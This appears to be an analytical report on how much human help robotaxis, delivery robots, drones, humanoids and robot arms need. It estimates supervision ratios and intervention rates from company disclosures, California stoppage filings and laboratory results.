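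In simulations, researchers choose how often the robots fail, and the fan-out they measure (the number of robots one person can supervise at once) depends directly on that choice. Participants who lose a simulated robot can start again, so these experiments can't measure how much time people would spend double-checking if a robot could hurt somebody.

### One supervisor, four robots, one hour underground

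The DARPA Subterranean Challenge tested supervision with real robots. DARPA, the American military's research agency, built an underground course of tunnels, caves and a mock subway station, and hid 40 objects in it, such as backpacks, phones and dummies of survivors. In the final in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes and one human supervisor. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the run of a University of Colorado team that came third. Its supervisor oversaw two wheeled and two four-legged robots, and steered them directly only to launch each one and on five later occasions.

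The supervisor intervened five times in an hour, for a total of 18 minutes. Ten of those minutes were spent driving a robot through fog that its planner couldn't handle. That drive and another through a narrow cave passage gave the team access to areas where it later scored eight of its 18 objects. A third attempt, down a flight of stairs, failed because the connection kept dropping out. The other two interventions were only precautions and took less than half a minute each.

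These times allow the fan-out formula to be compared with a real mission. The robots started one after another and two broke down before the end, so they worked for a total of about 176 robot-minutes. Dividing that by 18 minutes of interaction gives a fan-out of about ten, or eight if launch time also counts as interaction. The team fielded only four robots so that the supervisor could keep track of the data from all of them. Even with four, the supervisor was sometimes overloaded and missed three further objects despite receiving information about them.

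The interventions were only part of that workload. The supervisor also watched live video, checked the robots' reports and decided which to submit. For the six visible objects that the robots' software reported successfully, the supervisor had to go through 21 reports, ten of them false alarms. The supervisor also found five objects in the video that the software had missed. None of this work counts as an intervention, which is a large part of why the formula's answer is too high.

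In some ways, the run also makes the system look better than it was. Because of the staggered start and the breakdowns, fewer than three robots were working on average. The radio network performed better than the team had expected, and the supervisor had practised in full-scale rehearsals. Other teams relied more on their supervisors. *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, an earlier paper from the Colorado team (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021), reports that some relied heavily on them to coordinate the robots in the preliminary rounds. The best score in the final was 23 objects, but each team had only one scored hour, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the style of supervision and how much from chance events such as a robot slipping on a rock.

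One hour is also too short to give a good estimate of how often the robots need help. If interventions come at random, five in one hour is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from about two to twelve an hour. If they took as long on average as these five, twelve interventions would take 43 minutes of every hour, and the supervisor would have little time left to look for anything.

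## How much help do robotaxis, delivery robots and drones need today?

Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, and their operators log the exchanges between cars and remote staff. The companies therefore know how often their cars need help, but they have told the public very little about it. Outsiders can work out part of the answer from staffing figures and a count that California requires. Much less information is available for delivery robots and drones.

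### Seven companies decline to answer

In his letters of 3 February 2026, Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. None gave either figure. Several companies later sent his staff latency figures that were missing from their replies, but still did not provide these two, so they probably consider them more sensitive.

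The table summarises what the companies' letters offer instead, along with the most that remote staff can do to a vehicle.

| Company | Answer about frequency | Strongest power of remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Confidential, and misleading without a common standard | Suggest or approve a driving choice |
| Motional | No figure and no reason | Suggest a path, or direct the car to move or stop |
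| Nuro | Details could harm security, privacy or trade secrets | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Left the question out, citing trade secrets in general | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | A trade secret, and the raw count isn't "material" | Suggest a path, or creep a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | No figure and no reason | Suggest a path |

The trade-secret argument is plausible, because a rival that knew Waymo's cars requested help half as often as a year ago could judge how fast Waymo was improving. The senator wants the number because the public would learn the same thing. His office argues that cars that often need help still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely, and that this undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. It is most critical of Tesla, because Tesla's staff may drive the cars and because the company sells a driver-assistance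 system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

The office goes a little too far in treating the frequency of requests as a measure of autonomy. A cautious car may ask for confirmation of something it could have handled alone, so a high count could reflect a low threshold for asking. That is a reason to publish the count with an explanation rather than withhold it. Waymo's claim that the raw number isn't material is hard to reconcile with the surge of requests during the San Francisco power failure. The company also tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs.

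Zoox's letter gives some indirect evidence of how much its service depends on people. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if they have too much to do, it will bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Zoox would rather carry fewer passengers than leave requests unanswered for long. May Mobility wrote that most of its agents start at 7:45 or 9:45 in the morning and finish by six in the evening. Neither company's arrangement means that its cars would crash without remote staff.

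### What 70 agents can and can't tell us

Waymo reported that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Each week, the cars were driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides.

Seventy people around the clock make

70 × 168 = 11,760 staffed hours a week

and dividing these hours among the rides and miles gives

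11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

4,000,000 / 11,760 ≈ 340 miles per staffed hour

The average help per ride can't have exceeded 1.8 minutes, because agents can't have spent more time on the cars than they spent at work. The real figure must be lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting for requests. They also do work unrelated to steering round obstacles, such as checking whether a car is empty or dirty. The most senior agents deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing.

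The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent overstates how many moving cars each agent supports, because some of the vehicles are charging, parked or under repair. If the average speed was 15 to 20 miles an hour, including stops at lights, then driving four million miles a week took 200,000 to 267,000 hours. That is about 1,200 to 1,600 cars on the move at once, or 17 to 23 per agent. The speed is a guess, and the average doesn't show how the load differs between a Friday evening and four in the morning, but each agent probably supports closer to 20 moving cars than 43.

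None of this shows how many requests the cars send. If the 70 agents were busy half the time and each answer took 30 seconds, they would answer about 700,000 requests a week, or nearly two per ride. If each answer took five minutes, they would answer about 70,000, or one for every six rides. Most requests also resolve before anyone answers, and the cars could send many more of these without adding much to the agents' work.

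Some news reports have mistaken the number of people on duty for the number employed. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* describes the whole fleet as relying on just 70 people. To keep 70 people on duty day and night, Waymo and its contractors would need nearly 300 people on 40-hour contracts, or one for every ten vehicles. The same article puts the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles in September 2026. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be 54 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may well have added agents since February.

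### A count from California

In November 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, ordered operators to report "stoppage events". CPUC (2024) describes these as incidents in which vehicles get stuck during operations, and the underlying decision describes them as cases where vehicles "are not moving when they should be". The rule counts stops of at least 120 seconds, the same threshold used in Waymo's figures for the San Francisco power failure.

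The rule didn't immediately give the public much information. *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) describes the published reports as "highly redacted" because of the operators' confidentiality claims. When Waymo disclosed its stoppages during the power failure, it added that it was not giving up its confidentiality claim over the quarterly stoppage data.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, based on state filings. The cars drove 33.3 million miles and completed 4.08 million rides there that quarter, so they made about one stop every 206 miles, or one every 25 rides.

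This is the best public figure for how often a large robotaxi fleet gets help, but it could be too low or too high. Hubbard describes the stops as ones where the remote team helps a car, and doesn't mention the 120-second threshold. If the threshold applies, the count leaves out every request that an agent answered within two minutes and every request that a car sent while still moving. But Waymo argues that nobody can be certain a car needed the help unless an expert reviews the stop. Some of the cars might have driven on without help a few seconds later.

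Staffing levels suggest that the count of stops leaves out most of what agents do. The 161,824 stops come to about 73 an hour. If each took an agent five minutes, an average of six agents would be handling them at any time. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the state filings, lists 8.2 million miles for Waymo in California in February 2026, about half of the company's total, so roughly 35 of the 70 agents would have been serving the state. Spare capacity for busy periods explains some of the gap between six and 35. Short requests, cleanliness checks and work after collisions presumably explain much of the rest.

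The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Waymo had told the senator that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time. The only public series doesn't yet show that decline, but Waymo's claim could still be true. Two quarters are a short period, stops aren't the same as requests, and the company was expanding into new areas, where unfamiliar streets may have offset the improvements.

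The rate also depends on whether it is measured per ride or per mile. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3 per cent between the two quarters while its miles rose by 18 per cent, because cars drove much further without passengers. Nearly 48 per cent of the miles in the third quarter were empty. Calculated with second-quarter totals from Platform Aeronaut, the rate per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, although the cars were no more likely to get stuck on any given mile. An empty car can get stuck behind a double-parked van just as a full one can. Hubbard writes that remote help grows with miles driven and not with rides given.

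The figures for the last quarter of 2026 will be harder to interpret because the mix of roads will have changed. California ordered Waymo off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo calls its own wider freeway restrictions temporary, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). City streets probably produce more stops per mile than freeways, so the rate may rise even if the software improves.

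Waymo's cars drove about 270,000 miles a day in California in December 2025. At the ordinary rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, they would have made about 1,300 stops statewide on an average day. During that month's power failure, they made 1,593 stops in 11 hours in the affected part of one city. The comparison works only if the later rate and definition also held in December, but it suggests that agents faced more than a normal day's work for the state, most of it within a few hours.

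### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, disclosed more than any of the seven companies, though not voluntarily. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The New York Times reported the next month that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

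Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise told CNBC that a session began roughly every four to five miles, often before it was clear that the car needed help. The company also said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

These numbers are roughly consistent. A car averaging 12 miles an hour takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles. If it needs help for 2 to 4 per cent of that time, each session lasts 27 to 54 seconds, and one person could serve at most 25 to 50 cars under the fan-out formula. Cruise assigned each person far fewer cars than that, which was necessary to respond quickly when several cars needed help at once.

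Cruise's rate of one session every four to five miles isn't directly comparable with Waymo's rate of one stop every 206 miles. Cruise counted every session, including precautionary ones, while California's count for Waymo covers only cars that had stopped and needed help. The difference therefore doesn't show that robotaxis now need 40 times less help. Waymo hasn't published its total requests, and counting them might make the gap much smaller.

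The staffing figures don't clearly show an improvement either. Waymo's 11,760 staffed hours are 4 to 6 per cent of its estimated driving hours, so its agents could have been assisting each car for up to that share of the time. Cruise's share was 2 to 4 per cent, so Waymo's could have been just as high. Waymo's 17 to 23 moving cars per agent is also close to Cruise's 15 to 20. Still, Waymo's cars very likely need less help than Cruise's did, given that they complete many more rides in more varied places.

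### Ratios in China

Chinese companies report ratios more readily. According to the newsletter The AV Market Strategist, quoted by Human Progress, the robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached one remote operator for every 20 vehicles by early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of the year. Chinese regulators had long required about one operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule.

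The difference greatly affects costs. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 employees, so one operator per three cars means 1.4 employees per car, and one per 20 means about 0.2. A conventional taxi running day and night would need 4.2 drivers, so even one operator per three cars would save two thirds of the labour, though the company must also pay for the sensors, the computers and the depot.

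The newsletter's conclusion that Waymo is far ahead of Pony.ai rests on a shaky comparison of 43 vehicles per agent with 20. Waymo's figure includes every vehicle in its fleet, while Pony.ai's may cover only those in service. By the estimate above, Waymo had about 20 moving cars per agent, the same as Pony.ai. Agents who answer within seconds can handle a very large number of requests, so the ratio also can't show that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input, as the newsletter claims it does.

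A ratio that a regulator imposes is weaker evidence still. The requirement of one operator per three cars reflects how cautious the authorities were, and the operators may have sat idle for most of their shifts. Pony.ai chose its own ratio, which makes the figure somewhat more informative, but the company announced it on an earnings call to investors who wanted to hear that labour costs were falling.

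### Help from people outside the control room

All these ratios leave out the people who help in person. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), Waymo passenger Ditto Kasendar describes falling asleep on a six-minute ride home. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride had ended.

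Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, the city's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of the passengers needed to go to hospital. A taxi driver would have shaken most of the others awake, so the company has shifted this work from its own staff to the city's. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues in the same article that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving.

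Eleven calls a month are a small burden for a city of Austin's size and don't mean that the driving software failed, but they show that robotaxis will still need people when the software can handle every junction. The companies also pay gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open, since a car can't leave with an open door. A count of remote agents wouldn't include this physical help.

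The article also reports that more than 60 Waymo cars had to be moved after the San Francisco power failure. This closely matches the company's own filing. If the cars drove on after more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops, staff had to retrieve them after at most 63. Waymo adds that some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's depots need more people than its control rooms do. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers at each depot and service in 14 cities. With one depot per city, that would be nearly 1,000 people, more than three times the estimated number of remote agents. Most of them clean, charge and park cars between trips, which isn't supervision and which a fleet of ordinary taxis would also need to some extent. Fetching a stranded car does count as supervision here, but Waymo hasn't published how many roadside workers it has. Cruise's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle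 included a much broader group of workers than its figure of one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, and journalists have sometimes compared one company's broad count with another's narrow one.

### Who may move the car

The need for roadside staff depends partly on what remote staff can do. If a Waymo car stops on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

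Tesla's staff can do much more. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it at low speed. Tesla's letter is slightly inconsistent about when they may start driving, allowing it at 2 miles an hour or less in one passage and only from a standstill in another. Tesla reasonably argues that remote driving can get a badly positioned car out of the way before a field worker or the fire brigade could reach it. It describes such cases as rare but gives no number. Waymo's zero is the only figure in any of the letters for remote driving or anything close to it.

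Aurora, by contrast, designed its trucks so that nobody can operate the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely, Interiano wrote. This also protects against hackers, who would find no remote controls to use if they got into the system. But if a truck can't find a way forward and advice doesn't help, someone presumably has to go out and get it.

Remote driving and field recovery are therefore partial substitutes. A company that forbids remote driving can truthfully report none, but may send out more recovery vans as a result. Tesla might report more remote driving and fewer field recoveries. An outsider would have to add both kinds of rescue together to compare how much help the two fleets need, but neither company publishes figures for either kind.

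The type of help also changes as the software improves. At Motional, help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 to about 6 per cent of remote interactions, but these shares don't show how the total changed. If all other kinds of help stayed constant per mile, the total fell by 89 per cent. If the total stayed constant, the other kinds of help grew more than ninefold. The actual change could lie between these cases or outside them, and the letter doesn't explain what the remaining 94 per cent of interactions are about.

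Motional also feeds the paths that its agents have reviewed back into training, so that the software needs less help with similar scenes later. This implies that the easy cases disappear first, so agents may answer fewer questions but spend longer on each. Motional's cars typically still had a person on board to supervise, according to the senator's office, and that person may have dealt with problems that would otherwise have gone to a remote agent.

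### Speed, weight and a safe place to stop

Delivery robots and drones do a similar job to each other, but they need quite different supervision. Much of the difference comes from what happens when they stop. The energy that a moving vehicle can deliver in a collision, and the distance it needs for braking, are

*E* = ½*mv*²

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed and *a* how hard it brakes. The table uses typical round numbers, with braking of 2 metres per second squared for the delivery robot, 6 for the robotaxi and 4 for the other two.

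| Vehicle | Mass and speed | Energy | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 40 kg at 6 km/h | 56 J | 0.7 m |
| Delivery drone | 6 kg at 100 km/h | 2,300 J | 96 m, then it has to hover |
| Robotaxi | 2,200 kg at 50 km/h | 210,000 J | 16 m |
| Truck | 36,000 kg at 105 km/h | 15,000,000 J | 106 m |

The robotaxi has nearly 4,000 times as much kinetic energy as the delivery robot, because both its mass and the square of its speed are larger. When the delivery robot's software can't resolve a situation, the robot can stop within a metre and wait. It may block the way, but it is unlikely to injure anyone. Its owner can therefore use less capable software and have people help it more often. Low speed and weight make help less urgent but not less frequent, and a delivery robot may well need help more often per mile on a pavement full of bins, dogs and café chairs than a robotaxi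 does on a road.

Road crossings are the exception, because a robot that stops halfway across is in the path of cars. A cautious company might have a person approve every crossing. If a half-hour trip has six crossings and each needs 20 seconds of attention, the approvals take two minutes per trip, which limits the fan-out to 15 robots per person even if the robots never get stuck.

### Delivery robots

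Figures on how often people help delivery robots are scarce, and most come from the companies. Starship Technologies, which runs one of the largest fleets, has long described its robots as about 99 per cent autonomous. If that refers to travel time, a person spends 18 seconds helping on a half-hour trip, and one person could handle as many as 100 robots. The human share of the time could be much larger if the figure refers to distance, because robots that need help tend to be standing still. The figure probably also leaves out time that people spend watching without intervening.

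The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that the small Kiwibots delivering food in Berkeley, California, didn't plan their own routes. Workers in Colombia, who could each handle up to three robots, set points for them to follow and sent new instructions every five to ten seconds. The robots drove themselves from point to point, so this wasn't quite teleoperation.

Labour costs explain why companies want to stop using one worker for every three robots, or else hire in countries with low wages. At that ratio, a half-hour trip takes ten minutes of labour. At 20 dollars an hour that costs 3.33 dollars, which could use up most of a delivery fee. The Chronicle reported that the Colombian workers earned less than 2 dollars an hour, which lowers the cost to at most about 33 cents. Starship's 18 seconds would cost 10 cents even at the American wage. A company can therefore run a viable business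 with robots that need a lot of help, so operating hundreds of them is weak evidence that they are autonomous.

Passers-by also lift delivery robots out of snow or turn them round at a kerb. The robots' owners don't pay for this help and may never learn of it. If the log shows only that the wheels spun for a minute and then gripped, an engineer could easily conclude that the software freed the robot.

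### Delivery drones

A delivery drone has nothing near it for most of its flight, so it meets far fewer obstacles than a pavement robot. Its software can follow a planned route without help. The pilot mainly watches the weather, other aircraft and the state of the fleet, and orders drones to hold, return or land, but doesn't steer them. According to reports on Wing, Alphabet's drone company, one pilot in the United States may oversee up to 32 aircraft. The regulator accepts that number, but it doesn't show how often the pilot has to act.

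A drone can't wait for help the way a delivery robot can. Hovering drains the battery quickly, and if the drone has five minutes of charge to spare, help that arrives after six is too late. So when nobody answers in time, the drone has to fly home or land by itself, just as it does when it loses its link. That makes staff most useful for decisions that affect many aircraft, such as grounding all of them before a thunderstorm.

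In October 2025, two of Amazon's delivery drones, flying the same way one after the other, hit the same construction crane in Arizona. A person watching them might not have noticed the crane in time to save the first drone. But someone who saw the first one disappear might have been able to turn the second one back, depending on the gap between them. A supervisor with 30 drones to watch would have had to notice the loss, guess that its cause lay on the route and act before the second drone arrived.

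Other failures happen too fast for any supervisor to intervene. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that two Amazon drones had crashed during tests in Oregon the previous December after faulty sensor readings caused their software to register a landing. The software cut the motors while the drones were about 60 metres up, a height from which an object falls to the ground in about three and a half seconds.

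## How much help do humanoids and robot arms need today?

Humanoids and robot arms have to pick up, use and put down objects, while delivery robots and drones only have to carry them. Handling objects is harder to leave unsupervised than driving, and there is much less public evidence about it. No humanoid maker is known to publish anything like California's count of robotaxi stops. The best figures come from laboratories, where researchers choose the tasks and are on hand if something goes wrong.

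### Why handling objects is harder to leave alone

A car drives well largely by not touching anything. A robot hand has to touch things with the right force, which a camera can't measure. To hold a glass between two fingers without letting it slip, each finger has to press with a force of at least

*N* = *mg* / 2μ

where *m* is the mass of the glass, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ describes how well the fingers grip. For a 300-gram glass and a μ of 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.2, it is more than 7. The glass looks almost the same in both cases, and a robot that always squeezes hard will sooner or later break one.

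Humanoids fall furthest short of people in their hands, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). Touch sensors help with this. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a home robot whose hands sense touch and control their force, but concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

Objects also vary much more than roads do. Traffic follows rules and signs have standard shapes, but every kitchen has a different layout, and a shirt can land in a basket in countless ways. According to an interview in Nautilus, humanoids that can run and do backflips still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

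The third difficulty is stopping safely. A robotaxi can usually pull over, but a robot that freezes while holding a pan of soup must keep its grip to avoid spilling it. A two-legged robot also has to keep its balance while it waits. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its remote operator apparently disconnected. If a 30-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules, four times the energy of the delivery robot at walking pace.

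An arm bolted to a table can usually wait for help, because it can lock its joints and stay where it is. It may still need help as often as a humanoid with the same software.

Some handling tasks are also easier to leave unsupervised than driving because mistakes do little harm. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. Makers can therefore reduce the need for supervision by choosing low-risk chores, such as folding laundry rather than frying eggs.

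### Twenty steps in a row

Even harmless chores are long. Suppose a robot has to put away 20 pieces of crockery and gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that it finishes all *n* steps without help is

P(no help) = *p*ⁿ

The table applies this to 20 steps. The last column assumes that a person fixes each failed step and the robot then carries on.

| Success per step | Chores finished without help | Average interventions per chore |
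|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps may look excellent in a short demonstration, but it needs help about once in a 20-step chore. To finish 99 out of 100 such chores alone, it could fail only about one step in 2,000.

Retrying each failed step once, with the same chance of success, raises the success rate per step from 95 to 99.75 per cent and the share of chores the robot finishes alone from 36 to 95 per cent. This works only if the robot detects the failure and can still correct it, which it can't do after breaking a plate. Failures also aren't fully independent, since a cup left in the wrong place may block the next five.

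### NEO and the operator who comes by appointment

The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X wants NEO to do simple chores on its own and company staff to do harder ones by controlling the robot remotely.

According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that, from the first day, NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. 1X has since released new software and claims that NEO can now generate and carry out actions across "countless scenarios". The claim covers the range of things NEO can attempt but not how often it succeeds.

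*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from Smartmania, describes a Wall Street Journal test in which an operator controlled NEO. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Because a person was choosing the movements, better decision-making software wouldn't necessarily have made NEO faster. Its body, the controls and the delay in the link also limit what it can do.

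An owner who wants a harder job done books a session in an app and, at the agreed time, gives a remote operator access by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States whom the company calls an expert, wears a virtual-reality headset and guides the robot through the job. This is teleoperation, although BGR describes it as remote assistance.

The operator's labour makes this help expensive. At two minutes a garment, a load of 30 takes the operator an hour. At 20 dollars an hour, the monthly subscription would pay for 25 hours of an operator's time and leave nothing to pay for the robot. One operator can serve only one home at a time, so 1X can't offer much of this help unless most owners rarely use it.

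Booked sessions also don't help with sudden problems. If NEO gets stuck behind a chair when no session is booked, the nearest person has to free it. The owner then does the work of a chase team, and 1X may not record it as an intervention.

### What the operator sees

The operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at roughly the eye level of an adult, and hears what the robot's microphones pick up. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. Owners can end a session at any time and mark rooms the robot must not enter. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture.

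Smartmania points out the limits of these measures. Blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table or the dishes in the sink. A robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it, even autonomously. Blurring presumably doesn't disguise voices. A light on the robot's head warns only people who can see the robot and know what the colour means.

1X also wants the recordings for training. Børnich, its chief executive, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers share data from their homes to help improve the robot. Sharing is voluntary, and 1X promises that NEO works without it. But an owner who opts out of training still has to let the operator see the home during a session. Owners can instead control the robot themselves with a headset, which keeps strangers out but saves no work. This could still help someone who wants to assist an elderly parent in another city.

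### What the first deliveries have shown

So far the deliveries have shown very little about how much human help NEO needs. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X's factory in Hayward, California, is in production and that the company plans its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. Customers elsewhere have to wait until at least 2027. 1X doesn't appear to have published how many homes have a NEO, how many hours its operators work per home, or how often owners have to rescue the robot.

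SlashGear reports that Børnich predicted NEO would do most chores autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. Nobody outside the company can yet check this. Tesla is further behind and has pushed deliveries of its humanoid, Optimus, to late 2027. Musk reportedly blames hands, durability and AI for the delay (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

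### Factories and warehouses

A factory can remove many of the difficulties a robot would face in a home. The containers have the same shape every day, the floor is flat and a fence can keep people away. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, published in 2026 by the trade blog New Market Pitch, claims that every Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, works in a caged or separate zone because the robot can't yet detect people. If so, the fence replaces some of the supervision that would otherwise be needed to keep people safe.

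Agility Robotics' Digit has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia, under a contract that began in June 2024. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment analysis by Nexithon Technologies, says that Agility lists three robots at the site and claims about 98 per cent accuracy there "while on-task".

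This is a modest amount of work. Agility had already announced in November 2025 that the robots had moved 100,000 totes in about 370 weekdays, an average of about 270 a weekday for the whole site. If 2 per cent went wrong, somebody may have had to sort out about five a day. That isn't many, but "while on-task" presumably excludes the time when a robot stood still and was most likely to need a person.

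Agility also claims more than 65,000 operating hours across its customers' sites. Readers can't tell from those hours how much help the robots had unless the company also counts interventions, and Nexithon Technologies found no company that publishes uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Even the number of robots can be uncertain. The manufacturer Schaeffler says three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said his company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids. Possible reasons include human help, slow work and the price of the robots.

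Figure came closer to publishing an intervention rate. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loaded over 90,000 metal parts, and placed more than 99 per cent of parts correctly per shift. Its target was zero interventions per shift, but it didn't report the actual number. The robots averaged 72 parts an hour, so a ten-hour shift at 99 per cent would include about seven misplaced parts.

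UBTECH has said more about how productive its robots are than about how much human help they need. An executive told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 humanoids were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as people, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. Any human help the robots need would further reduce the saving from using them.

Another Chinese robot, PIABOT's G2, completed 2,283 repetitive tasks on a seat-belt part in an eight-hour trial without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its error rate is about one in 760 tasks. This is a good result for repetitive work, but a single day can't show how well the robot would perform if a supplier changed the part.

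Warehouse arms show more clearly how remote help can work at scale. When one of Plus One Robotics' arms can't find a place to grip a parcel, it sends a picture to a remote worker, who marks a suitable spot, and the arm then picks up the parcel by itself. The company has long claimed that one worker can provide this kind of remote assistance to up to 50 arms. If each answer takes five seconds, the fan-out formula gives a limit of about 14 requests an hour for each of the 50 arms. At 1,000 parcels an hour, that is about one request for every 70 parcels. The 50-to-1 ratio therefore doesn't show that the arms are almost fully autonomous, since each could be requesting help every four minutes. The arrangement works because the question is simple and an arm that has stopped is safe.

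### What learned policies manage in laboratories

Laboratories publish the success rates that companies leave out. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tested a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence on a pair of robot arms. The table lists the main results and the time limit for each attempt.

| Task | Time limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts | 200 s | Above 90% |
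| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Above 90% |
| Fold and label a cardboard box | 600 s | About 90% for each part |
| Fold one T-shirt with its collar up | 200 s | 97% |

Practice on the robots more than doubled the number of espressos and button-up shirts finished per hour, and roughly halved the failures. Speed matters for supervision too, because most failures on the box task happened when the robot ran out of time, and a person stepping in then would have found it slow rather than dangerous.

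The team also ran the system for 13 hours straight making espresso drinks. At 200 seconds a drink, it could make 234 drinks in that time, and a policy with a 90 per cent success rate would spoil about 23 of them. A continuous run may therefore still include failures and need a person to clean up after them.

Failures don't always lead to interventions either. Dyna Robotics, another American company, reported in April 2025 that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4 per cent success and no human help. The robot folded about five napkins badly but could go on to the next one each time, whereas a robot can't always continue after spilling hot water.

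By 2026 researchers were training a single policy on whole fleets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, used 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT for eight tasks, such as restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The longer tasks took three to five minutes. The average success rate for whole tasks reached 95 per cent, usually after a few hours of practice on the robots. That is much better than 95 per cent per step, but a robot doing five such tasks in a row would still finish all of them only 77 per cent of the time.

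Robots would need technicians even if their policy never made a mistake. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that 96 robots running at once had a local fault every 22 minutes on average. If that counts faults anywhere in the fleet, each robot had one about every 35 hours. Faults took up 1.3 per cent of total robot time, so a typical fault stopped a robot for about 27 minutes, and one or two of the 96 were down at any moment. A laboratory with technicians nearby can manage that, but a household that used a robot all day would have it break down every few days.

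### Unfamiliar rooms

It is harder to say how much these results would drop in a new home. Amin and colleagues report that their robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. This is encouraging, but one task in one home isn't enough to estimate how often robots would need help.

Physical Intelligence studied the question more directly with an earlier model, pi0.5, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 2025 the company found that a policy trained on data from about 100 places did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test home itself. pi0 did less well in the simulated tests by Fei and colleagues. Both results can be right, since pi0.5 is newer than pi0 and had more varied training. However, Physical Intelligence was testing its own product.

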